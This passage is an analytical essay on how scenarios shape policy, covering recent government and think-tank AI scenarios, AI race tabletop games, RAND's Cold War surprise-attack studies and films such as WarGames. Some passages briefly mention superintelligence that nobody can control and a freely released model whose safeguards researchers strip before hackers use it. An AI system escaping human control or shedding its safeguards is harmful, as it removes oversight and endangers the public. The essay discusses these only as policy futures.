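Two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same level of AI. In both, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030, but skilled people are still better at strategy and other open-ended work. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Rules for a handful of large American companies might therefore be enough in Slow Burn, but they would leave much of the danger in Open Frontier unaddressed. An official who considered only how fast AI was improving would not see that the two scenarios may need different rules.

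In a similar pair of scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession, only half of the people AI replaces find other work, and much of the profit goes abroad. A welfare system that depends on wage taxes would then lose income just as more people needed it.

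The last scenario, Take-Off, closely resembles the race ending of AI 2027. Both include a leaked memo that does not stop anyone from using the AI. Officials who use the set read Take-Off alongside four other scenarios, and the Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any of the five is.

The office also reports that in most of the futures, AI keeps improving, a few companies dominate the most advanced work, and some organisations adopt AI much faster than others. These findings partly reflect how the office built the scenarios. Even its lowest score for capability means AI "substantially more capable" than today's, so none of the five scenarios could have shown AI failing to improve. The scenarios also generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, though the office acknowledges that laws, costs or distrust could keep use low even if AI were very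 capable.

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the earlier set to test their policies. For the new set, it gives the example of the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to its own work and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about them. The case study describes this process in detail but does not mention any policy that the department changed as a result.

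The health department also assumed that AI would be highly capable. It thought the important question was how the British health system would use such AI and who would profit from it, so it tested its plans only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Like the ministry, it made the mistake of leaving out the stalled future. In that scenario, Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and a hospital plan that relied on AI to save staff time might well fail.

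The Bank of England is using narrower scenarios. According to The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*, a Russian-language news report, the Bank is simulating markets in which AI agents do the trading, to find out when they would all act alike and make a crash worse, and whether different goals would reduce the problem. It is also adding AI scenarios to its tests of how well the financial sector would withstand cyberattacks and other disruptions. A test like this can expose a weakness in a particular system, which somebody then has to fix. It is much harder to say who should act on the finding that AI may displace many workers.

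### Which futures to leave out

Scenario writers have to discard most possible futures. For *The future of AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. It treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into five scenarios, each with two endings.

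One of the five, Plateau, shows how a branch point can help a planner. By 2027 AI progress has slowed, and the leading company bets on one last, enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people keep using the tools they have. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A group of researchers removes its safeguards, and hackers then use it against shops, logistics networks and local governments, most of which had ignored warnings to improve their security.

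A government in early 2027 could not know which ending was coming, but cybercrime rises even in the hopeful one, so better security for small organisations would be worth paying for in both. A ban on releasing powerful models is harder to judge. It would prevent the attacks in the second ending, but in the first it would block the freely available models that keep prices low.

However, the full set is not a fair test of such a ban. The Centre for Future Generations says in its account of the method that it left out futures in which developers release very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered these futures unlikely. A ministry that tested the ban against this set would therefore miss the case in which the ban did the least good.

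The organisers of a Canadian workshop chose its futures in a similar way and were open about favouring the extreme ones. In March 2025 about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives, met in Ottawa for a day. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the organisers Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how they combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, then picked five of the 30 resulting combinations.

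Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030. In one, rival companies or governments each control a superintelligence. In another, a single company or government controls the only one, and in the third nobody can control it. The organisers prioritised the extreme futures because these are harder to deal with and governments usually neglect them. They think control of a superintelligence is highly unlikely, but they included the two scenarios that assume it because some companies and politicians are counting on it.

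The workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the whole range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of this would be too serious to ignore. The argument is reasonable, but it does not come from the scenarios, which describe what might go wrong if superintelligence arrived but give no evidence about whether it will.

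The report also lists suitable responses for each future but does not test any single policy against all five. Such a test would have exposed a conflict. If AI stalls, the report advises encouraging people to use it as widely as possible. If AI keeps improving quickly but falls short of human level, the report warns that using it too widely could make essential systems fragile and gradually push people out of decisions, and it suggests that countries may need to agree on limits. A government promoting AI today would have to look for early signs that distinguish the two futures so that it knows when to stop.

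The one-day workshop in Ottawa produced recommendations for governments in general, such as arms control agreements for military AI and a halt to superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Canada could not carry out either of these alone, so it is difficult to trace any decision back to the workshop.

### Playing it out

In a tabletop exercise, other people play the officials' rivals and may do something the designer had not thought of, whereas a written scenario fixes the rivals' actions in advance. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Four teams usually play two countries and two technology companies. Each turn, every team invents up to two actions and decides how to direct its AI research, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the consequences.

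In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams playing companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it in their own research. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and the losing side often turned to military action to stop the other from using its AI. The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals, but players found it hard to trust one another even after signing an agreement.

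These results are weaker evidence about real governments than they might seem. The game begins with something close to a race, so it is unsurprising that the players race. Its rules also set a research path toward ever more powerful AI, so no game can show what happens when progress stalls. Most of the players were students, researchers or people who already worked on AI, and the types of group that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list include no government departments. If the governments in the game react slowly, that may only show that people interested in AI expect governments to be slow.

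The three facilitators whose recollections make up the study had also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases and add that the game is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore the future. The facilitators themselves became much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may have learned this from their players, but overseeing 15 or 20 such races, as each of them did, may also make anyone find them more believable.

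The games are better evidence about agreements. When a player signs a deal and then cheats, the others learn what they forgot to check, and that lesson holds even if the story is unlikely. The lesson would be even more useful if the players were the officials who would have to negotiate the real deal.

In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, former US senator Sam Nunn played the president, and others with experience of high office played his advisers. They soon ran short of vaccine and had to decide who should get it. Later that year, after the September 11 attacks and the letters containing anthrax, the US government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. People often cite the exercise as a success for this reason. It had shown officials what a shortage would be like, but the real attacks might have led the government to order the vaccine even without the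 exercise.

Dark Winter also relied on an assumption about how many people each patient would infect, and critics have argued that the number was too high. With a lower number, fewer people would have died in the exercise and the country would have needed less vaccine, but full hospitals and disputes over authority would still have been a problem. The exercise was therefore better evidence that the authorities needed a plan than that they needed a particular number of doses.

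### Shell's success and the experiments

The most famous example of scenarios succeeding comes from business. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, led by Pierre Wack, used a method descended from Herman Kahn's to describe a future in which oil-producing countries raised prices sharply. When the oil shock came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about that possibility. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the common view that Shell came through the crisis significantly better than its competitors, and note that the case made scenario planning popular with other companies.

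The story is plausible, and it shows that a scenario can help without predicting when an event will happen, because managers who have already considered the event can recognise it sooner and argue about it less. But the story is weak evidence. Nobody can observe how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and an oil company can beat its rivals for many other reasons. Much of what people know about the episode comes from articles Wack himself wrote in 1985. Companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly have had less reason to publish their experience.

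Experiments can supply the comparison missing from Shell's story. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is an improvement if their first ranges were too narrow, as people's usually are. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less likely to be swayed by how a decision was framed. However, students have little at stake in such exercises, with no minister or budget to defend.

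In a study published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked people with experience in transport planning to judge long-term investments before and after reading scenarios. The scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in the scenario they had just read and fell if it did badly. After working through several scenarios, they tended to prefer investments they could adapt later.

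That preference for flexible investments is much like choosing Q, and it is some of the best evidence that a set of scenarios can improve a plan. But the same practitioners also changed their minds after each story, as an official might after reading only about the fast future. More stories do not always help either, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios could lead experts to overestimate the probability of too many outcomes. These experiments all measured what people thought at the time, and none followed a government long enough to see whether its policy worked.

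## How did surprise-attack scenarios shape Cold War nuclear planning?

In the summer of 1951, analysts at RAND began a study for the US Air Force on where to base its bombers. Their work produced a scenario in which the Soviet Union destroys most of those bombers on the ground. American officials moved aircraft and changed procedures because of it. The case shows that a scenario can change real policy and can also cause harm, some of which the analysts foresaw.

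### Bombers on the ground

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) began with the Air Force's plans for 1956. Under these plans, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, would keep most of them on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. When war began, it would move nearly all its medium bombers to about 70 bases overseas. Basing planes near their targets saved fuel but also put them closer to the enemy's planes. Five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where submarines could attack with almost no warning.

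One alternative was to keep the bombers in the United States and refuel them in the air. The analysts calculated that this would make a campaign against Soviet industry more than three times as expensive as landing the bombers to refuel. They recommended keeping the bombers there and using the overseas bases only for short refuelling stops.

The American bases were also vulnerable. If the Soviet Union aimed 120 atomic bombs at SAC and the bombers had too little warning, SAC would lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning, it would lose under 20 per cent. The analysts therefore wanted radar data on unidentified aircraft to trigger an evacuation automatically. They suggested making the trigger sensitive enough to go off two or three times a year, which would give the crews practice. The evacuation order was separate from any order to attack.

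RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) examined the threat expected in 1961. In one of the many attacks it modelled, about 500 Soviet heavy bombers fly fairly directly towards the United States. Radar in the far north detects them, on average, more than four hours before they reach the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC). About 120 get through the defences, and only 12 per cent of SAC's aircraft take off ready for combat. Many others escape, but they need fuel, crews or repairs, and a second Soviet wave could hit the airfields where they gather.

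The analysts considered this attack easier for the United States to handle than one it might face by 1960, when a Soviet bomber might be able to fly around the radar line and arrive by way of Mexico. They complained that official war games fixed the amount of warning in advance instead of letting the Soviet side try to reduce it. In those games the Soviet attack devastated the country, but SAC always struck back, and officials took this as proof that their plans worked.

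RAND's own scenario also wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would have about 500 heavy bombers. The analysts thought this was cautious because earlier intelligence had underestimated Soviet strength, but the Soviet Union never built anything close to that many. The mistake weakened their argument less than it might have, because RAND also found that far fewer than 250 aircraft could devastate bombers parked in the open if the attack arrived unnoticed.

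### The power to strike second

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that a country deters an attack only if it can still retaliate afterwards. He was replying to the many writers in the late 1950s who thought nuclear war was very unlikely because each side could destroy the other. The article caused a sensation when published in January 1959, according to The Defense Post (2024).

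Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a country with 10,000 missiles would still be foolish to attack one with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. This assumes that the bombers would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack of that size.

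A retaliatory force also had to meet six requirements, of which survival was only one. It had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that might be in shelters. For example, if a force started with 1,000 bombers and 70 per cent of those remaining met each of the last five requirements, only 168 would destroy their targets.

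Buying more bombers or spreading them over more bases would not solve this problem. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about $500 million over five years, and a single Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker would destroy at least ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar it spent.

He thought Soviet leaders might attack without being reckless, because they would compare the danger of attacking with the danger of waiting. Waiting could seem more dangerous if they faced a spreading revolt in Eastern Europe or expected the Americans to strike first. If both sides' forces were vulnerable, each side's only hope would be to strike first. By this reasoning, the United States also benefits if Soviet forces can survive an American attack, because Soviet leaders who expect to keep their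 missiles have less reason to fire them early.

The surprise-attack scenario was most valuable because it gave planners a reason to put missiles in submarines and underground shelters, and a way to recognise weapons that looked impressive but would not survive an attack. Wohlstetter used it to argue against the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They would be within easy reach of Soviet weapons and slow to fuel, so they would be of little use for retaliation, but they could still be used to strike first, which made them a provocation. In 1962 the United States secretly agreed to remove its Jupiters from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

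Wohlstetter was less convincing about how confident an attacker could be. He argued that American uncertainty about Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviet Union, which would know its own weapons and could choose when to attack. But a Soviet planner would have had to rely on hundreds of weapons that nobody had ever fired together, and one mistake could have led to the destruction of Soviet cities. Wohlstetter himself warned against believing early claims about new weapons, citing an American missile whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 to $2 million, and Soviet engineers presumably had similar problems.

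### The 90 per cent figure

Critics of this kind of planning often cite the statistic that in 1960, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear-war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Montgomery and Nelson take it from Kanwisher's *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy* (1989). They do not say how many scenarios there were, or whether the count covered war games, research studies or both.

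It is unclear where the scenarios came from, so the 90 per cent figure deserves little weight. A study of whether bombers can survive a surprise attack has to assume one, and if most of the scenarios came from such studies, the figure would be unremarkable. If they came from everything RAND wrote about how a nuclear war might start, it would be good evidence that RAND's analysts had neglected the other ways.

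Kanwisher argued that bad arguments survive in security debates, even after critics have exposed their flaws, because they fit people's mental shortcuts. She held that the most extreme scenarios had distorted strategic priorities by drawing attention away from less dramatic but more likely dangers. A war could also start through an accident, a misread signal or an escalating local conflict, and measures against a planned attack might do nothing to prevent these.

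Some evidence for this comes from people who had worked at RAND. Schelling (1960), an economist and former member of RAND's senior staff, complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists, who had at least been more explicit about it in print. Wohlstetter considered non-nuclear weapons important for smaller wars but thought research on them had "pitifully small budgets".

However, these complaints also show that some leading analysts had not forgotten the other dangers. Wohlstetter discussed accidents and limited wars at length in the same article that made the surprise-attack scenario famous. Rowen (1959) asked in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* whether deterring a well-planned surprise attack would settle the problem of general war. If the scenario crowded out others, it probably did so more in budgets and public debate than in the thinking of the analysts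 who wrote it.

Critics also call a surprise attack highly unlikely, but this is hard to establish. *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (Scoblic, 2023) cites the historian Francis Gavin's summary of the evidence in three numbers: two atomic bombs used in war, nine states with nuclear weapons, and no nuclear wars. The absence of an attack might mean that the Soviet Union never wanted to make one, that protected American forces deterred it, or that both countries were lucky. Defenders of the scenario can't use the peace as proof either, because if they treat an attack as evidence that they were right and its absence as evidence that their advice worked, no outcome could count against them.

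An improbable event can still be worth planning for, and Kahn's defence of thinking about nuclear war applies here too. Wohlstetter gave the example of an accidental war in which defences might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. If the yearly chance of such a war were 1 in 1,000, those defences would save an average of 70,000 lives a year. RAND's programme to protect the bombers was also cheap, at about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, so it would have been hard to justify rejecting it just because an attack was improbable.

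### High alert and accidental war

The case for precautions against surprise attack is weaker if the precautions can themselves cause a disaster. Strategic Air Command could protect its bombers by having crews ready to leave within minutes or by keeping some armed planes in the air, but both made accidents more likely. Wohlstetter acknowledged that alertness, dispersal and mobility raised the risk of an unintended war, "to a smaller extent but still significantly". He pointed to recent accidents involving B-47 bombers in Morocco and South Carolina and expected more.

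He did not show how he knew that the added risk was smaller, and high alert is worth having only if it was. Suppose, for illustration, that putting the force on alert removes four-fifths of the chance of a deliberate attack and adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the chance of an accidental war. The two effects balance if the chance of a deliberate attack without the alert is 0.5 per cent a year. If that chance is 1 per cent, the alert removes 0.8 points of risk and adds 0.4, so it makes the country safer. If it is 0.2 per cent, the alert removes only 0.16 points, so it makes war more likely.

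Planning for the worst case works well when the precautions are harmless in every other case. A planner can therefore justify stronger shelters without knowing exactly how likely an attack is, but can't justify keeping forces on high alert that way, because a force that reacts quickly to a real attack may react just as quickly to a false alarm.

One Air Force procedure that dealt with this problem was the "fail-safe" rule. Bombers that took off on a warning had to turn back unless they received an order to continue, so a bomber with a broken radio would go home. The alternative was to have them continue to their targets unless recalled. If 300 bombers took off on each false alarm under that rule, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the recall message, the chance that at least one would fly on to attack would be about 3 per cent for a single alarm and 45 per cent over 20 alarms.

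Montgomery and Nelson argue that surprise-attack scenarios led governments to put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert and to design decision-making systems entirely for speed. "Entirely" overstates the case for RAND, whose analysts wanted SAC to react faster but also said that the country could not plan to start a war on the strength of intelligence reports. At best, they wrote, the answer to whether the Soviets were about to attack would be "Perhaps." They wanted graded responses, so that a weak warning would lead only to steps that commanders could reverse.

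Missiles made it harder to keep to that principle. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, February 1954) concluded that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. Unlike a bomber, a missile could not be reliably recalled after launch, and leaders who feared losing their missiles on the ground had only minutes to decide whether to launch them. Shelters and submarines reduced this pressure, as Wohlstetter had hoped, but the United States also kept many land-based missiles ready to launch at short notice.

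Protecting nuclear forces and keeping them on high alert can both be traced to the surprise-attack scenario. Protected forces gave leaders time to wait for better evidence, while forces on high alert left them less room for mistakes. In 1966 and 1968, B-52s on airborne alert crashed at Palomares in Spain and near Thule in Greenland, scattering radioactive material from their hydrogen bombs. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles.

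Haste may also change what people decide. *Shooting From the Hip* (2025) reports an experiment under time pressure, a survey and an analysis of Cold War texts, all of which support the view that people lean towards deterrence when they think intuitively and towards diplomacy when they think carefully. If so, a system that leaves officials ten minutes to think may affect their choice as well as the quality of their information. McDermott (2026) expects hypersonic missiles and military uses of AI to increase the time pressure on nuclear powers.

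### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The next month a committee of outside experts led by H. Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND, gave President Eisenhower a secret report on how to defend the country. Kahn was one of the committee's consultants. The report warned that Soviet missiles could soon threaten SAC's bombers on the ground, and called for more missiles, better protection for the bombers and a large programme of fallout shelters. Its conclusions soon leaked to newspapers.

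Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviet Union would have many more long-range missiles than the United States. This was a dominance story, in which whoever gets a technology first gains lasting power over rivals. In this story, the Soviet Union would have enough missiles to destroy Strategic Air Command (SAC) in a morning, or threaten to, and the United States would have to give way.

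The number of missiles an attacker needed depended on their accuracy. In 1956 RAND assumed that an early Soviet missile could destroy unprotected bombers within about four nautical miles. Half of the missiles might land within two miles of their target, but RAND thought a distance of five miles or more was more likely. A common approximation for the chance that one missile destroys its target is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the radius of destruction and C is the distance from the target within which half the missiles land.

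If half the missiles aimed at a base land within two miles of it, a single missile has a 94 per cent chance of destroying the bombers there. If that distance is five miles, the chance is only 36 per cent, and the attacker needs six missiles to raise it above 90. SAC planned to have 55 bases in the United States. To have a better than 90 per cent chance against each one, the Soviet Union would have needed 55 of the more accurate missiles or 330 of the less accurate ones, even if every missile worked. If planners underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, a force they expected to threaten only a few bases could therefore threaten the whole bomber force.

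American intelligence agencies had projected a rapid build-up of Soviet long-range missiles, but in September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate to a small fraction of the earlier projections. The United States was ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders had built very few of their first model, which was huge and slow to prepare, and were waiting for a better one.

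Before reconnaissance satellites, American analysts could see little of the Soviet interior, so they tended to estimate how many missiles Soviet factories could build instead of how many they were building. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting about mass production. RAND's scenario did not produce these inflated numbers. A similar scare over Soviet bombers had already come and gone in the mid-1950s, before Wohlstetter's article made the surprise attack famous. The scenario explained why an estimate of a few hundred Soviet missiles was frightening, by describing how that many might disarm the United States.

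The armed services also had an interest in how many missiles the Soviets were thought to have. Air Force intelligence generally gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. All three services knew about the danger of a surprise attack, so the scenario can't explain why they disagreed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on Wohlstetter's article, used his argument to call for "overwhelming" deterrent strength. But Wohlstetter had argued that even many weapons might deter nobody if they could not survive an attack, and RAND had taken no position on whether SAC needed more bombers.

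The missile gap debate returned to the kind of reasoning that Wohlstetter had attacked. Politicians compared the number of missiles on each side, but by his argument the United States could have been ahead in missiles and still in danger, or behind and quite safe. His was the best-known argument about surprise attack, yet the public kept its frightening scenario and ignored his advice not to judge safety by missile counts. Kanwisher later agreed with him, listing the belief that deterrence requires matching the enemy's forces among the fallacies that survive because they feel right.

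John F. Kennedy and other Democrats kept the idea of a missile gap alive in their election campaigns by accusing Eisenhower's government of letting the country fall behind the Soviet Union. Eisenhower could not answer fully without revealing secret intelligence. After Kennedy won the presidency in 1960, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and the White House hurried to play down the remark.

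The Kennedy administration continued to expand the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes after the September 1961 estimate. Minuteman missiles were in underground silos and Polaris missiles on submarines, so both were much harder to destroy than parked bombers. Wohlstetter's scenario gave a good reason to build weapons of this kind, but much less reason to build so many of them once the Soviet force turned out to be small.

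## Did novels and films about nuclear war change policy?

RAND delivered its scenarios, along with calculations and recommendations, to the Air Force, which had paid for them. Novelists and film-makers usually reach leaders by chance. Several of their stories are still credited with changing American policy, mostly because a president read or watched one and the government later took related action.

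That is weak evidence, because presidents see many films and governments make many decisions. Suppose a president watches 300 films in eight years, 30 of them touch on defence, and after each of these there is a 10 per cent chance that the government will issue a related order within 15 months regardless of the film. On average, three films would appear to have changed policy, and the chance of at least one coincidence would be about 96 per cent.

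A stricter test has four conditions: the leader read or watched the work, the leader asked for something because of it, a decision followed from that request, and other causes do not explain the decision just as well. This test can miss changes of mood, because a story can trouble a leader for years without leading to any request. A work that fails the test may therefore still have had an influence that nobody can demonstrate.

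### WarGames and the Pentagon's computers

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the main computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a third world war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, in a meeting about a new nuclear missile with senior officials and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and told them the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

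This account comes from Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to a series of memos, studies and meetings and, fifteen months later, to a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the case one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

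Reagan certainly saw the film and asked a question because of it, but it is less clear whether his question led to the later decision on the same subject. The government had adopted a policy on protecting its telecommunications in November 1977, and in the summer of 1983 a member of the National Security Council staff gathered a small group to rewrite it. A note filed with the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) dates the group's first meeting to 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had written the draft.

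That draft covered computers as well as telecommunications. The CIA official who wrote the note thought this significantly changed the policy's scope and called the NSA's new role controversial. If *WarGames* affected the directive, its most likely effect was the addition of computers, since the film had drawn the president's attention to them.

But the CIA's deputy director had computers taken out of the draft directive. In February 1984 his staff learned that the NSA had written a new version containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version", according to a routing note in papers from the CIA (1983). Officials would probably have found it harder to remove computers if they had thought of the directive as the president's answer to *WarGames*.

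The agencies fought largely over who would be in charge. Under the existing policy, department heads could organise their own communications security as they saw fit. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* warned that the new directive would give this responsibility to the NSA director.

The directive Reagan signed on 17 September 1984 covered computers. *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984) justifies this on technical grounds, saying that new electronics were erasing the distinction between computers and telecommunications. It presents foreign intelligence services as the main threat and adds that terrorists and criminals could use the same methods. It does not mention the film, but this proves little, because nobody would expect a national security order to cite a film. Officials were to start with computers connected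 to telecommunications lines, which is how the teenager gets into NORAD, but anyone worried about foreign spies would have started there too.

Others in Washington were asking for much the same thing. In October 1983 Congress's auditors called for a comprehensive policy, arguing that the government could lose more data because it was keeping more of it on computers. GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) summarises their testimony. A House subcommittee published a report on computer security the following April. These other causes may not be entirely independent of *WarGames*, since it was in cinemas in the summer of 1983 and members of Congress could have seen it too.

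The older warnings can't have come from the film. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) starts its history in 1965 and puts the US government and military among the first to recognise the danger. In 1967 Willis Ware, who ran RAND's computer science department, warned that once many people could access a computer from unprotected places, an intruder in one part of a network could get into the rest. The Pentagon was about to launch ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Its chief scientist begged his superior not to burden the project with security requirements, which he compared to asking the Wright brothers to carry twenty passengers on their first flight.

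Ware also helped with the film. Around 1980, its two screenwriters were worried that a military computer would have no connection to public telephone lines, and RAND's press office sent them to Ware, who had helped design the NORAD software. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a line open, and that anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Ware's warning thus reached the president through the film, sixteen years after the engineers had put it aside.

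Vessey took Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once been an NSA analyst. Kaplan (2016) identifies Latham as the main author of the directive that followed. It put the NSA's director in charge of protecting the government's systems and made whoever held Latham's Pentagon post chairman of the committee that would write the detailed rules. Latham already had a view on the question, and his former agency stood to gain from the answer. He may still well have been right about the danger, as Ware had come to a similar view long before.

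*WarGames* probably let such officials cite the president's interest, which may have sped up the revision of the policy or helped extend it to computers. It is hard to credit the film with more, because the government already had a policy to revise, a technical reason to extend it and an agency eager to do so.

The film's story about accidental nuclear war had no visible effect on the directive. In the film, the Air Force hands control of its missiles to a computer because some officers hesitate to launch them. The computer can't tell a game from a war, and it shows NORAD a Soviet attack that isn't happening. A similar false alarm had occurred in November 1979. But officials treated Reagan's question as one about computer break-ins, and NSDD-145 did not change the procedures for launching missiles. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity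 Policies* has a subtitle thanking the film's star for "the lack of accidental nuclear wars", a risk the directive did not address.

Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the directive put an agency barred from spying on Americans in charge of civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill overriding the directive. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version in July 1990. According to Kaplan, the subject then disappeared from high-level politics until intruders broke into real systems during the Clinton administration, whose senior officials had forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

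### The Day After and the Reagan diaries

Reagan watched *The Day After* six weeks before it was broadcast. The television film depicts a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, Reagan called the film powerful and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983).

A diary is better evidence of a leader's feelings than a memoir, because the writer doesn't yet know how events will turn out. Reagan's diary leaves little doubt that *The Day After* upset him, but it is much less clear what he thought should follow. He concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to ensure that there was never a nuclear war, which supporters of more missiles and supporters of arms control could both agree with.

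By 18 November the administration had a plan for the broadcast. In his diary that day, Reagan called the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" that his government would "take over" by saying it showed why existing policy had to continue. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on the same network right after the film. Gizmodo concludes from the diary that Reagan thought the film validated his tough approach to the Soviet Union. That conclusion fits the plan for Shultz's appearance but doesn't account for the rest of the entry.

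On the same day, Reagan and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, without being soft on them, that it had no intention of attacking. He also attended a briefing on the complete American plan for a nuclear war and called it "a most sobering experience".

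Montgomery and Nelson, drawing on the political scientist Beth Fischer, suggest that a briefing on the war plan made Reagan sensitive to the risk of nuclear war and that *The Day After* then made him more sensitive to it. If they mean the briefing of 18 November, the order is wrong, because he had seen the film more than five weeks earlier. The film might have made the briefing more disturbing by giving him a Kansas town to picture when the generals listed targets. But he had asked for the briefing in October 1981, two years before he saw the film, so the film can't have prompted the request.

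Reagan was also looking for a way to talk to Moscow before the film depressed him. On 7 August 1983 he recorded that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had answered his handwritten letter and wanted to keep corresponding privately. Montgomery and Nelson add that Reagan's reading of the Bible had already led him to expect Armageddon in the form of a nuclear war.

People who credit the film are usually thinking of Reagan's later turn to arms control. He spoke more warmly about dialogue from January 1984, first met Mikhail Gorbachev in November 1985, and signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles in December 1987. Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 explains the treaty's timing much better than a film Reagan had seen four years before the signing. The film might have made Reagan readier to accept what Gorbachev offered, but his diary entries about it record no request that it prompted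 or decision that depended on it.

A former companion who watched hundreds of films with Reagan wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking. He was writing 35 years later, and Reagan's diary shows that at least one other film affected the president deeply. But the recollection does suggest that Reagan kept that reaction largely to himself, whereas he recounted the plot of *WarGames* to a room full of legislators.

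*The Day After* might also have changed policy through its audience. According to the notes published with Reagan's diary, about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November. An audience of that size could press a government to negotiate, but viewing figures don't show whether anybody changed their mind. Shultz's appearance could also have strengthened or weakened viewers' support for the government's nuclear policy, so a survey that only compared opinion before and after the evening would measure the combined effect of the film and the government's reply.

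### Four novels and a summit

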